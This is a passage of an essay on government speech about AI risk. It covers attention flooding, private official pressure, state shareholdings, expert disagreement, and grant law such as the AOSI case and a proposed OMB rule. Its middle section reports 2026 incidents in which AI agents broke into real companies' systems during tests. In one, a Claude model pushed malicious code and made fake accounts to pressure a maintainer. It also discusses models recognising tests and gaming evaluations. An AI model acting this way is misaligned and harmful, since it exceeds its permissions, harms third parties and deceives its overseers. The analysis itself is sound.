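
Promoting one position sometimes draws attention to the others. An official campaign can make people curious about a subject they had ignored, and a reader who wants to check a warning may look for someone who denies it. The White House order to say "Super Intelligence" gave reporters a reason to quote Gavin Newsom and Bernie Sanders, who opposed the president. But the time a busy person spends on the news varies much less, and some of it goes to wars and football.

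The effect also depends heavily on how much someone reads. A person who reads four of the messages, picked at random, has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing nothing from the doubters before the government joins in, and about 31 per cent afterwards. Someone who reads twenty will almost certainly see something from the doubters either way. Flooding therefore mostly affects people who pay little attention to AI, who are probably the majority of voters in most countries.

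Unlike in the example, people are not equally likely to see every message. Wu notes that social media companies show people material that matches their existing interests, so a committed doubter may never see the government's warnings. A hundred copies of one advertisement also contain only one argument, and readers can skip the rest after seeing a few. The arithmetic covers only what people read, so whether official messages change their minds or discourage critics from speaking has to be measured separately.

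### Private words from a powerful speaker

Schiller is similarly suspicious of official speech, but she worries more about whom a government addresses than about how much it says. Her article in the *New York University Law Review* divides disputes over government speech into three kinds: disputes over what the government funds, over private messages it adopts as its own, and over whether it has persuaded or coerced someone.

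Officials in all three kinds of dispute can argue that they were only stating the government's view. The usual safeguards are voters and other constitutional protections, but Schiller thinks neither works when an official pressures a company in private. Voters can't object to an email they have never seen. A court applying another protection, such as due process, would need to know the official's motive, which is hard to prove. The official can then claim to be stating a view while getting a company to silence someone else.

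Her main example is *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states sued the Biden administration, alleging that it had pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The public learned of the administration's messages to the companies only because of the lawsuit. In one message, a White House official accused Facebook of not "trying to solve the problem" and warned that the White House was considering its options. The administration's lawyers replied that a government is entitled to promote a policy. A trial court and an appeal court found that officials had gone too far, but the Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials caused their injuries.

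An AI company could receive the same kind of message. Suppose one of its researchers publishes an estimate that its next model has a one-in-five chance of escaping control. An official who wants AI to grow quickly phones the company, calls the estimate irresponsible and mentions a pending government contract. The company takes the estimate down. The official has not banned anything and would say the call was ordinary advocacy. An official who wanted tougher laws could make the same call about a researcher who put the chance at one in a million.

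Schiller suggests that courts presume coercion when the official speaker was not visible to the public. The government would then have to prove that it did not get its way through threats of prosecution or regulation. This seems fair where only the government has the records, though it could discourage useful contact. A public testing body that privately told a company about an error in its safety report might have to prove, years later, that it had not threatened the company. Written records of such conversations would make this much easier to prove.

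She overstates the gap when she concludes that the targets of such pressure have no constitutional protection. Coercion is unlawful by her own account, and the Supreme Court said so again in *NRA v. Vullo*. Officials are shielded because threats are hard to discover and prove. Her article also does little to support the argument about scarce attention. She finds the fear of flooding "less convincing" where the government funds a message openly, because voters can see the spending and because companies, billionaires and foreign governments can now compete with it. They plainly do so on AI, as the private campaigns of more than $100 million during the 2026 elections show.

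### A government with a stake in the answer

If government support for one view holds back the others, it matters how the government chooses which view to support. Critics on both sides of the AI debate say that governments choose whichever view suits them.

The first argument against governments that reassure the public about AI concerns their spending on it. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* lists a British commitment of £1 billion to AI infrastructure, a European Union plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, and Pentagon contracts worth $200 million each. The campaign group compares this spending to the support that governments once gave to oil, coal and tobacco, often at their own citizens' expense. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to the US government for as little as $1, which helps to make their products hard to replace. Officials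 whose departments rely on a product have a reason not to tell the public that it is dangerous.

Some governments may become part-owners as well. In June 2026 PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* reported that both Trump and Sanders were interested in public stakes in AI companies. Reports followed in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, linked the idea to political pressure over the risks of AI models and over whether Americans should share in the profits. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted that the idea raised questions about conflicts of interest in regulation. If a frightening official report took $100 billion off the company's value, the government's stake would lose $5 billion.

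Governments that warn about AI risk have a different interest, which is power. In a December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden administration of pressing AI developers to build the administration's ideas of bias and misinformation into their systems, and of funding research into tools that could censor speech online. They urged Congress to avoid needless regulation of AI because it would give officials leverage over the output of AI systems. If they were right, a government that exaggerates the dangers of AI can gain control over a technology that many people now use to find information.

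Many Americans share the worry. In a May 2025 poll described in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, 69 per cent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. FIRE is a free-speech organisation, and the poll measures suspicion of the government rather than misconduct by it. The congressional staff had interests of their own, since they worked for the party about to take the White House from the administration they were accusing. Their report was mostly about censorship, so it has little bearing on whether AI could escape control. Privacy International's article is mainly about personal data in public services, and it doesn't show that any government lied about AI risk to protect an investment.

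An interest can also make a message more believable. If a government owned shares in an AI company and still warned people about the company's products, it would be speaking against its own financial interest. But governments have several interests at once. The British government wants to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", according to a plan that Privacy International quotes, and public alarm can also bring it new powers. Knowing that a government has something to gain isn't enough to tell which way it leans.

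It helps to know which part of a government is speaking, because an investment ministry that calls AI safe and a regulator that calls it dangerous both stand to benefit from being believed. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by asking a body that owns no shares in AI companies, buys no AI systems and gains no powers from its findings to assess AI. It could also disclose its shareholdings in its publicity about AI, as newspapers disclose their ownership when they report on their owners. Readers who know that the state owns 5 per cent of a company can then discount the state's praise of it.

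### Whether less influence means less freedom

Defenders of official advocacy can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the campaign held the doubters back. The doubters published 50 messages before the government's campaign and could publish 50 during it. They lost readers, but they had no right to a fixed number of them. If a charity or a film star had added the 100 messages, the doubters would have lost just as many readers, and hardly anyone would say that their speech had been restricted. If losing readers to a new speaker counted as a restriction, every new speaker would restrict all the others, and being restricted in this sense would not be grounds for objection.

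The same arithmetic can also favour official speech. Suppose AI companies publish 90 reassuring messages, their critics publish 10, and the audience reads only 100 messages in total. If the government adds 80 messages on the critics' side, the audience reads 50 from each side instead of 90 and 10. The legal scholar David Cole, whose 1992 article Schiller summarises, defended government speech partly as a counterweight to private wealth. Someone who condemns the government's 100 messages in the first example but welcomes its 80 here is relying on an idea of fair debate that doesn't follow from the scarcity of attention alone.

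Geoffrey Stone, a law professor, replied to Wu in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued that flooding has become a pressing problem only because American courts have been so successful at stopping outright censorship. If the government could still imprison its critics, nobody would worry much about being drowned out. Stone accepted that official advocacy might one day go far enough to be unconstitutional, but found it hard to say "when too much is too much". He left most of the remedy to citizens, who can learn to allow for distortions. If Wu is right, that is a lot to ask, because allowing for distortions also takes attention.

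In another reply to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Rebecca Tushnet, also a law professor, compared drowning out speech with making companies print warnings on their products, which helps to show when drowning out becomes a restriction. Courts consider whether a required warning is so large that it interferes with the company's own message. A law that made every leaflet about AI, for or against, give three-quarters of its space to an official statement would restrict speech even though it banned no opinion, because the state would be taking space that belonged to the speaker. A separate official leaflet in the same post takes only some of the reader's time. Tushnet thinks the two may be versions of one problem, but the reader can throw the official leaflet away, and the writer of the other leaflet still decides what goes in it.

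The defenders seem right about liberty, but that doesn't answer the taxpayers' complaint about fairness in *Stanson* and *McKenna*. The complaint is stronger if attention is even partly fixed, because people who disagree with the campaign then lose readers to it while also helping to pay for it. Promoting one view may therefore be unfair to people who hold others.

Promoting one position is still usually less harmful than restricting one. If the government publishes 100 messages, the doubters' 50 messages remain available to anyone who looks for them. After an effective ban, readers can't find any of the 50, and other doubters learn that it is safer to keep quiet. If the government's forecast turns out to be wrong, journalists and scientists can go back to arguments that most people missed, as long as someone dared to publish them. A court can also identify a ban more easily than unfair promotion,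 because no judge could say what share of the public's attention each opinion about AI deserves.

This advantage shrinks when time is short. A voter who finds the doubters' best report a week after a referendum on AI cannot use it in deciding how to vote, much as if the government had banned it until polling day. The Irish and Californian limits on publicly funded campaigns make the most sense in the last weeks before a vote, when critics may not have time to win back lost readers.

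## How far AI risk is settled and how far it is disputed

A government that promotes one view of AI risk is less unfair to people who reject that view if they are plainly wrong. Hardly anyone objects when a health ministry says that smoking causes cancer and gives no money to people who deny it. Many would object if the ministry told them that a long life is better than a short and enjoyable one. Many people think a state must be neutral about contested values, but few think the same about established facts. Whether a government should be neutral about a claim on AI therefore depends largely on which of the two the claim resembles.

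People who fear AI and people who want faster development both have a motive to misclassify claims about its risks. The first group gains if officials present a forecast of catastrophe as science, and the second gains if they treat a documented failure as a matter of opinion. Sorting the evidence by kind of claim makes both misclassifications easier to spot.

### What AI systems have done

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published a brief about the breach in September. The accompanying UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the "default interpretation" that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.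 It also raises a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe case, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. An official who quoted only the lesson about cybersecurity, or only the one about hidden goals, would be accurate but misleading.

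Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

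Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including the fourth case's. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case as serious.

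Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. A ministry could publish the first figure to alarm people or the second to calm them. People most need to know how often Claude attacks a real system when it has a live connection and a target within reach, and neither figure measures that. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

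Anthropic's account of the cause also changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. The letter said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled this better. The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, but not everything it did there.

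In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and it reported no harm from the incident. The institute later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

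Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why its successors did better. Better training would be good news, but if the models behaved well because they recognised a test, the results are much weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. A government can report the improvement as a fact, but it would go beyond the evidence by announcing that the problem had been fixed or that the models were only pretending.

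### How likely a catastrophe is

No one has observed a catastrophic loss of control, so estimates of its probability rest on judgement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

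The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but groups of that size should not differ so much by chance. The wording apparently changed the answers, perhaps because mentioning loss of control brought a particular disaster to mind. Answers also varied widely, with between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, putting the chance at 10 per cent or more. The survey dates from late 2023, before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

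More discussion doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between estimates of AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists in the field, gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly generalists with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

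The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. They expected one of the best to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon the danger will arrive. A minister who told the public that experts can't agree whether AI is dangerous would be misdescribing these experts.

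*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects to the use of such figures. It argues that the probability of heads comes from many coin flips, while a poll about an unprecedented event only collects personal judgements, and that calculating with them gives a false impression of precision. The inconsistent answers in Grace's survey support this argument. But a government that refuses to use numbers still has to judge how likely a disaster is before it decides what to spend on preventing one. Publishing a figure at least lets critics see and dispute that judgement.

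Better measurements would help, but researchers have not agreed on how to make them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a model scores well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training has taught it to game the test. A government can state as fact that Claude entered four systems without permission, but if it gives a 5 per cent chance of extinction, it has to say whose judgement that is.

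### Agreeing with a conclusion and doubting the grounds

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that current models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they act on aims their makers did not intend, and rated it low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence.

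METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had kept out of the public version.

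A doctor might reason similarly about a healthy-looking patient of twenty whose scan came out blurred. The patient is probably fine because he is young, and the scan adds almost nothing to that judgment. His age will also become less reassuring as he gets older. Anthropic's models are becoming more capable, so the main reason for METR's agreement will likewise weaken even if nothing else changes.

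This makes the review easy to misuse. A government that wanted to reassure people could truthfully announce that independent experts agreed the risk was low, but leave out the condition that judgement depended on, as Britain's chief medical officer did when he called beef safe. One that wanted to warn people could quote "far from adequate" without mentioning that the reviewers accepted the rating. A fair summary needs only two sentences, but it has to include both the conclusion and the reason for it.

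The reviewers' independence had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

METR also found gaps between Anthropic's conclusions and its evidence in other 2026 reviews of the company's reports. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from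 the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

METR had far more access for that last review, but the public did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help rival developers. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Official messages have the same problem, because a government that repeats such a finding asks citizens to trust two organisations whose evidence they can't examine.

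### From a probability to a policy

Suppose everyone accepted the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be nearly ten million deaths. One person might say that no company should be allowed to impose that risk. Another might answer that cancer kills about ten million people a year, so AI that brought a cure forward by one year would save about as many.

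Some people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and on the expected loss still disagree on two questions that more safety tests won't settle: whether a small chance of everyone dying is worse than a near-certain loss of the same expected size, and who may take that chance on others' behalf.

In 2026, agreement about the risk from current AI models settled little about policy. Anthropic rated the risk from its current models low, and METR agreed. Yet Cotra counts Amodei among the industry leaders who think the danger of losing control of AI is now urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. The two positions are compatible because the rating covers models that existed in July, while the call for a slowdown concerns their successors. Someone else could accept the same rating and conclude that development can continue without slowing.

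### An international report that recommends no policy

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known attempt to separate evidence from policy. World leaders called for it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He led more than 30 writers, and over 100 experts guided the report.

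The British government commissioned the report, as the policy institute IISD notes. The government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated, provide the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. The money and staff therefore come partly from a government with its own AI policy to defend. The main safeguard is that the writers had full discretion over the content. A panel of representatives nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD gave technical feedback but could not require changes.

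The choice of advisers and reviewers is another safeguard. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could end humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts, as did civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The report handles dissent less openly. Bengio and colleagues considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate". According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. The summary presents disagreement as a set of open possibilities: AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. It doesn't name who favours each possibility, so readers can't tell whether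 Hinton and Narayanan differ about them. The public would learn more from a signed note of dissent like those judges write.

The International AI Safety Report recommends no policy because it is meant for governments that will make different choices. It describes an "evidence dilemma": if governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes both mistakes without saying which is worse, as a neutral account should.

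It is harder to be neutral about which risks to include. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition narrowed its focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, leaving the broader concerns mainly to other bodies such as the UN panel. It announced the change and justified it on the grounds that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. But a government that used the report as its only guide to AI risk would learn much more about loss of control than about biased hiring software.

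The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, follows a similar rule that its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can tell governments how far emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, but not that they should choose that limit. AI researchers can't yet offer many such estimates, because they have no agreed way to calculate how much a slowdown in development, or a given safety test, would reduce the chance of losing control of AI.

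The two bodies also give governments different roles. Government delegates approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which lets them weaken inconvenient wording but makes the summaries hard to disown afterwards. The AI report doesn't need such approval, so governments can disown it more easily. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed, though its backing would not have made the evidence any stronger. China, India and most of the large European countries nominated members of the report's panel, but this doesn't mean they endorsed the report.

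### What the UN's panel has published

The UN's scientific panel has a wider membership and a wider subject. According to the UN, its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution. The General Assembly asked the panel for annual reports that are relevant to policy but not prescriptive. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the Council on Foreign Relations writes that governments want such bodies to take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. It says an institution that fails to balance the two loses its authority.

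The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, including the science of AI, AI's economic effects, human rights, child safety and the environment. They cover much of what the safety report had left out.

The people presenting the findings were less restrained. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said in the press release that the risks of the present course "are too high", which is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a scientific finding. The release also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, but left out the other side of the evidence dilemma, the drawbacks of acting too soon. In launch remarks published by the UN (2026), the Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the "single lesson" he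 drew from the report was that governments and the public lose influence over where AI leads for as long as it develops without common rules. He then added his own message to governments, "Do not wait". As a political leader, Guterres is free to argue for a policy, but listeners could easily have mistaken his advice for the panel's.

Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so when both express concern about loss of control, a government should not present them as two fully independent confirmations. The overlap doesn't show that either is wrong, and each involves many other people.

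Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the definition of AI in the panel's preliminary report is biased because it makes the people who design and train AI systems less visible than earlier OECD and EU definitions did. He writes that the panel apparently tried to be neutral but ended up engaging in politics, because leaving developers out of the definition makes it harder to hold them responsible. He acknowledges that the report elsewhere names decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of harm. However, the definition can be repeated in laws and speeches without that passage.

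### Whether a focus on extinction is neutral

Loi and colleagues make a broader complaint about an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a government that focuses on preventing it seems to take no side. Measures against discriminatory software or polluting data centres, by contrast, set one group's interests against another's. They argue that the focus on extinction looks impartial because it avoids those disputes, and that it draws attention and money away from people AI is harming now.

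They particularly blame the practice of multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, which gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today. A violation of someone's dignity or rights has no obvious number, so the calculation leaves it out. The method therefore rules out the belief that rights may never be traded for larger benefits, although nobody has refuted that belief. They add that the focus on distant dangers suits AI companies, which can fund research into them while avoiding responsibility for present ones.

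The argument works well against an agency that ranks the dangers of AI by expected deaths and calls the ranking scientific. It works less well against concern about extinction in general, which doesn't depend on there being trillions of future people. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and killing people also violates their rights. The size of a danger also doesn't show that preventing it must come at the expense of people harmed by biased software. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on the two kinds of harm could be complementary.

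Events since they wrote in September 2025 have weakened two of their other points. They contrasted concrete present harms with "imagined catastrophes", but AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems during tests. Those breaches were far less serious than extinction, but they are new evidence about whether people can control AI. They also argued that worrying about superintelligence costs AI companies nothing in the short term. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed a form of training to improve safety, and a slowdown can be expensive for firms in a race.

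A government that talks only about extinction favours some citizens' concerns over others', however widely people share the wish to survive. Talking only about discrimination, data centres and working conditions would also favour some concerns over others, and would leave citizens unprepared to judge whether to slow down the development of more powerful systems.

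## When funding, editing or deleting information suppresses a view

Citizens can judge an official claim about AI only if someone has studied the question and the results are available to them. Governments fund some of that research, and they also write, revise and remove documents about AI. American courts allow a government to choose what it funds, but not to use the funding to control what recipients say outside the funded work.

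### What a grant may demand

The University of Virginia used compulsory student fees to pay the printing bills of student publications, but it refused to pay for *Wide Awake*, a Christian newspaper, because the paper promoted a belief about God. In *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the refusal was viewpoint discrimination. The university could limit the fund to certain subjects, but it could not exclude papers for writing about those subjects from a religious standpoint. A shortage of money did not justify the exclusion either. On this reasoning, a university that pays for student magazines about technology must pay for one that predicts an AI catastrophe as well as one that mocks the idea.

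An arts funder can't work like that, because it has to turn most applicants away. In 1989 members of Congress were outraged that the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) had helped fund exhibits of Robert Mapplethorpe's homoerotic photographs and Andres Serrano's photograph of a crucifix in urine. Congress cut the agency's budget by $45,000, the exact amount the two exhibits had received. The next year it told the agency to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' beliefs when judging applications. Four performance artists who had been refused grants challenged the new clause.

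The Supreme Court upheld the clause by eight votes to one in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the clause only required the agency to consider decency and did not rule out any opinion. She also reasoned that complete neutrality is impossible when grants are meant to reward the best art. But she added that the Court would face a different case if the agency turned its subsidies into "a penalty on disfavored viewpoints".

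Research grants resemble arts grants more than printing bills because someone has to rank the proposals. A panel may reject a study of deceptive AI because the experiment is badly designed. If it rejects well-designed studies only when they seem likely to find danger, or only when they seem likely to find none, it imposes the penalty O'Connor described. This is hard to prove because a hostile official can find a flaw in almost any proposal. Applicants also adapt without being told to. O'Connor accepted that artists might shape their work to suit the funder, and a computer scientist might likewise write "reliability" instead of "loss of control".

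The clearest limit on grant conditions comes from a dispute about HIV funding. From 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars for groups fighting the disease abroad, but they could not spend the money on promoting prostitution and had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infection, and they also feared having to censor discussions they funded with their own money.

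In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), or *AOSI*, the Court struck down the second condition by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from those that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The first condition already kept federal money from being used to promote prostitution. The second required a group to profess a belief, which it could not then deny in its work outside the programme.

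Under this test, a government that funds a laboratory to measure how often AI systems disobey may forbid the laboratory to spend the grant on campaigning for or against a pause in AI development. It may not require the laboratory's director to declare that AI is or isn't under control. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a government could choose helpers who share its aims. That is sensible for some jobs, since a ministry running a campaign against voice-cloning scams needn't hire someone who thinks the scams are harmless. It is much less sensible for research, which has little value if the researchers have agreed on the answer beforehand.

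Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear", because a government can often describe its programme in a way that makes the condition seem part of it. An earlier case, *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), gives some guidance. Congress had paid lawyers to represent poor people in welfare claims but forbidden them to challenge the welfare laws. The Court struck down the restriction, partly because it distorted what lawyers do. A grant for safety tests that let the laboratory report only the passes would be open to a similar objection. Although the restriction would apply only to funded work, the government would be paying for promotion and presenting it as testing.

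Foreign recipients have less protection. In 2020, in a sequel to *AOSI*, the Court held that foreign organisations working abroad have no rights under the First Amendment. Under State Department grant terms published in the Federal Register (2026), a foreign group that receives aid through a grant-holder may not promote "gender ideology" anywhere outside the United States. The limits on what American groups may say apply only within the funded programme. Similar terms about AI could probably stop a foreign laboratory, but not an American one, from publishing warnings at its own expense.

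### When a government cancels a grant

Cancelling a grant does more damage than refusing one, because the researcher has already hired staff and begun the work. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has cancelled billions of dollars in grants, often because they did not fit its policies. In *Thakur v. Trump*, a case brought by University of California researchers, a federal appeals court concluded in August 2025 that agencies had probably discriminated by viewpoint when they cancelled grants linked to diversity, equity and inclusion. A judge in New York had reached a similar conclusion about humanities grants a month earlier.

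Courts have also ruled on restrictions that apply before a grant is awarded. *A New Rulebook for Federal Grantmaking* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. NEA*, in which a court found that the National Endowment for the Arts had violated the First Amendment by restricting grants for projects it deemed to promote "gender ideology".

Researchers who win this argument may still not get their grant money back. Also in August 2025, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the National Institutes of Health stop paying about $783 million in grants while a lawsuit continued. The majority thought claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. It did not decide whether officials had punished anyone for their opinions.

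None of these cases was about AI risk. The plaintiffs' cases were stronger because the government had cancelled grants in bulk and named the ideas it objected to. An agency would leave the same kind of evidence if it searched its files for "AI safety" and cancelled every matching grant, but not if it turned down, on scientific grounds, a single researcher worried about AI risk.

### A proposal to put appointees in charge

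On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, proposed new rules for almost all federal grants. Senior political appointees would review each discretionary award before an agency issued it. Where applicable, the award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. Peer review, in which other experts judge a proposal, would be only advisory. An agency could end a grant that no longer matched its priorities, and the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that those priorities could change after the award.

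The budget office planned to finish the rule by 1 October. It was still a proposal on 7 December, McLean (2026) reported in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that there had been almost half a million responses and that opponents were threatening to sue. In July leading universities and research groups asked the administration to withdraw the rule, Singh (2026) reported in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*.

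Supporters say the rule would let the public see where its money goes. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2026), a conservative think tank, expects more predictability and less fraud and waste. Another argument for the rule is that appointees, unlike peer reviewers, answer to an elected president. But the ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, calls the rule a "thinly veiled attempt to usurp power".

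A president can prioritize studies of AI-assisted cyberattacks over studies of AI in farming without treating any opinion unfairly. A research priority becomes unfair when it favors a particular conclusion. An appointee who has heard the president call warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" has an obvious reason to reject a study of how AI might escape control. Under a president who feared AI, the same clause could be used to reject a study of how rarely AI systems disobey.

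The power to cancel grants could affect results even if officials never used it. Suppose a laboratory wins $900,000 over three years to test whether AI systems hide their aims. After a year it has spent $300,000 and found that they often do, while the agency's leaders have been telling the public that AI is under control. The laboratory can publish now and risk the remaining $600,000, or it can wait two years. Arnold & Porter add that the rule would replace fixed payments with repayment of money already spent, so a laboratory in a dispute could also be left with costs that haven't been repaid. A laboratory would face the same choice about publishing if its result were reassuring and the government were alarmed about AI.

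The rule would also generally stop grants from covering journals' publication fees unless a law required it or the agency approved it in advance, case by case. The restriction mentions no viewpoint, but an official deciding individual requests could approve fees for welcome findings and reject the rest. Officials would be much less tempted to do this if they made each decision before the results were known and recorded their reasons.

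One part of the proposal would protect dissent. Public bodies that receive grants, including state universities, could not discriminate by viewpoint when providing services for events on their property, even if no federal money paid for the event. For example, a state university could not charge a group that warns about AI more for security than a group that promotes it. However, the same proposal would let the government choose which research to fund based on the president's priorities.

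EducationCounsel's *Overview FAQs of OMBs Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) explains that the rule generally covers only what recipients do with federal money. A separate proposal from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would also restrict what they do outside funded programmes. *AOSI* is a more direct obstacle to that proposal where the proposal affects speech, but is less useful to a recipient objecting to hiring rules.

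### Grants without a competition

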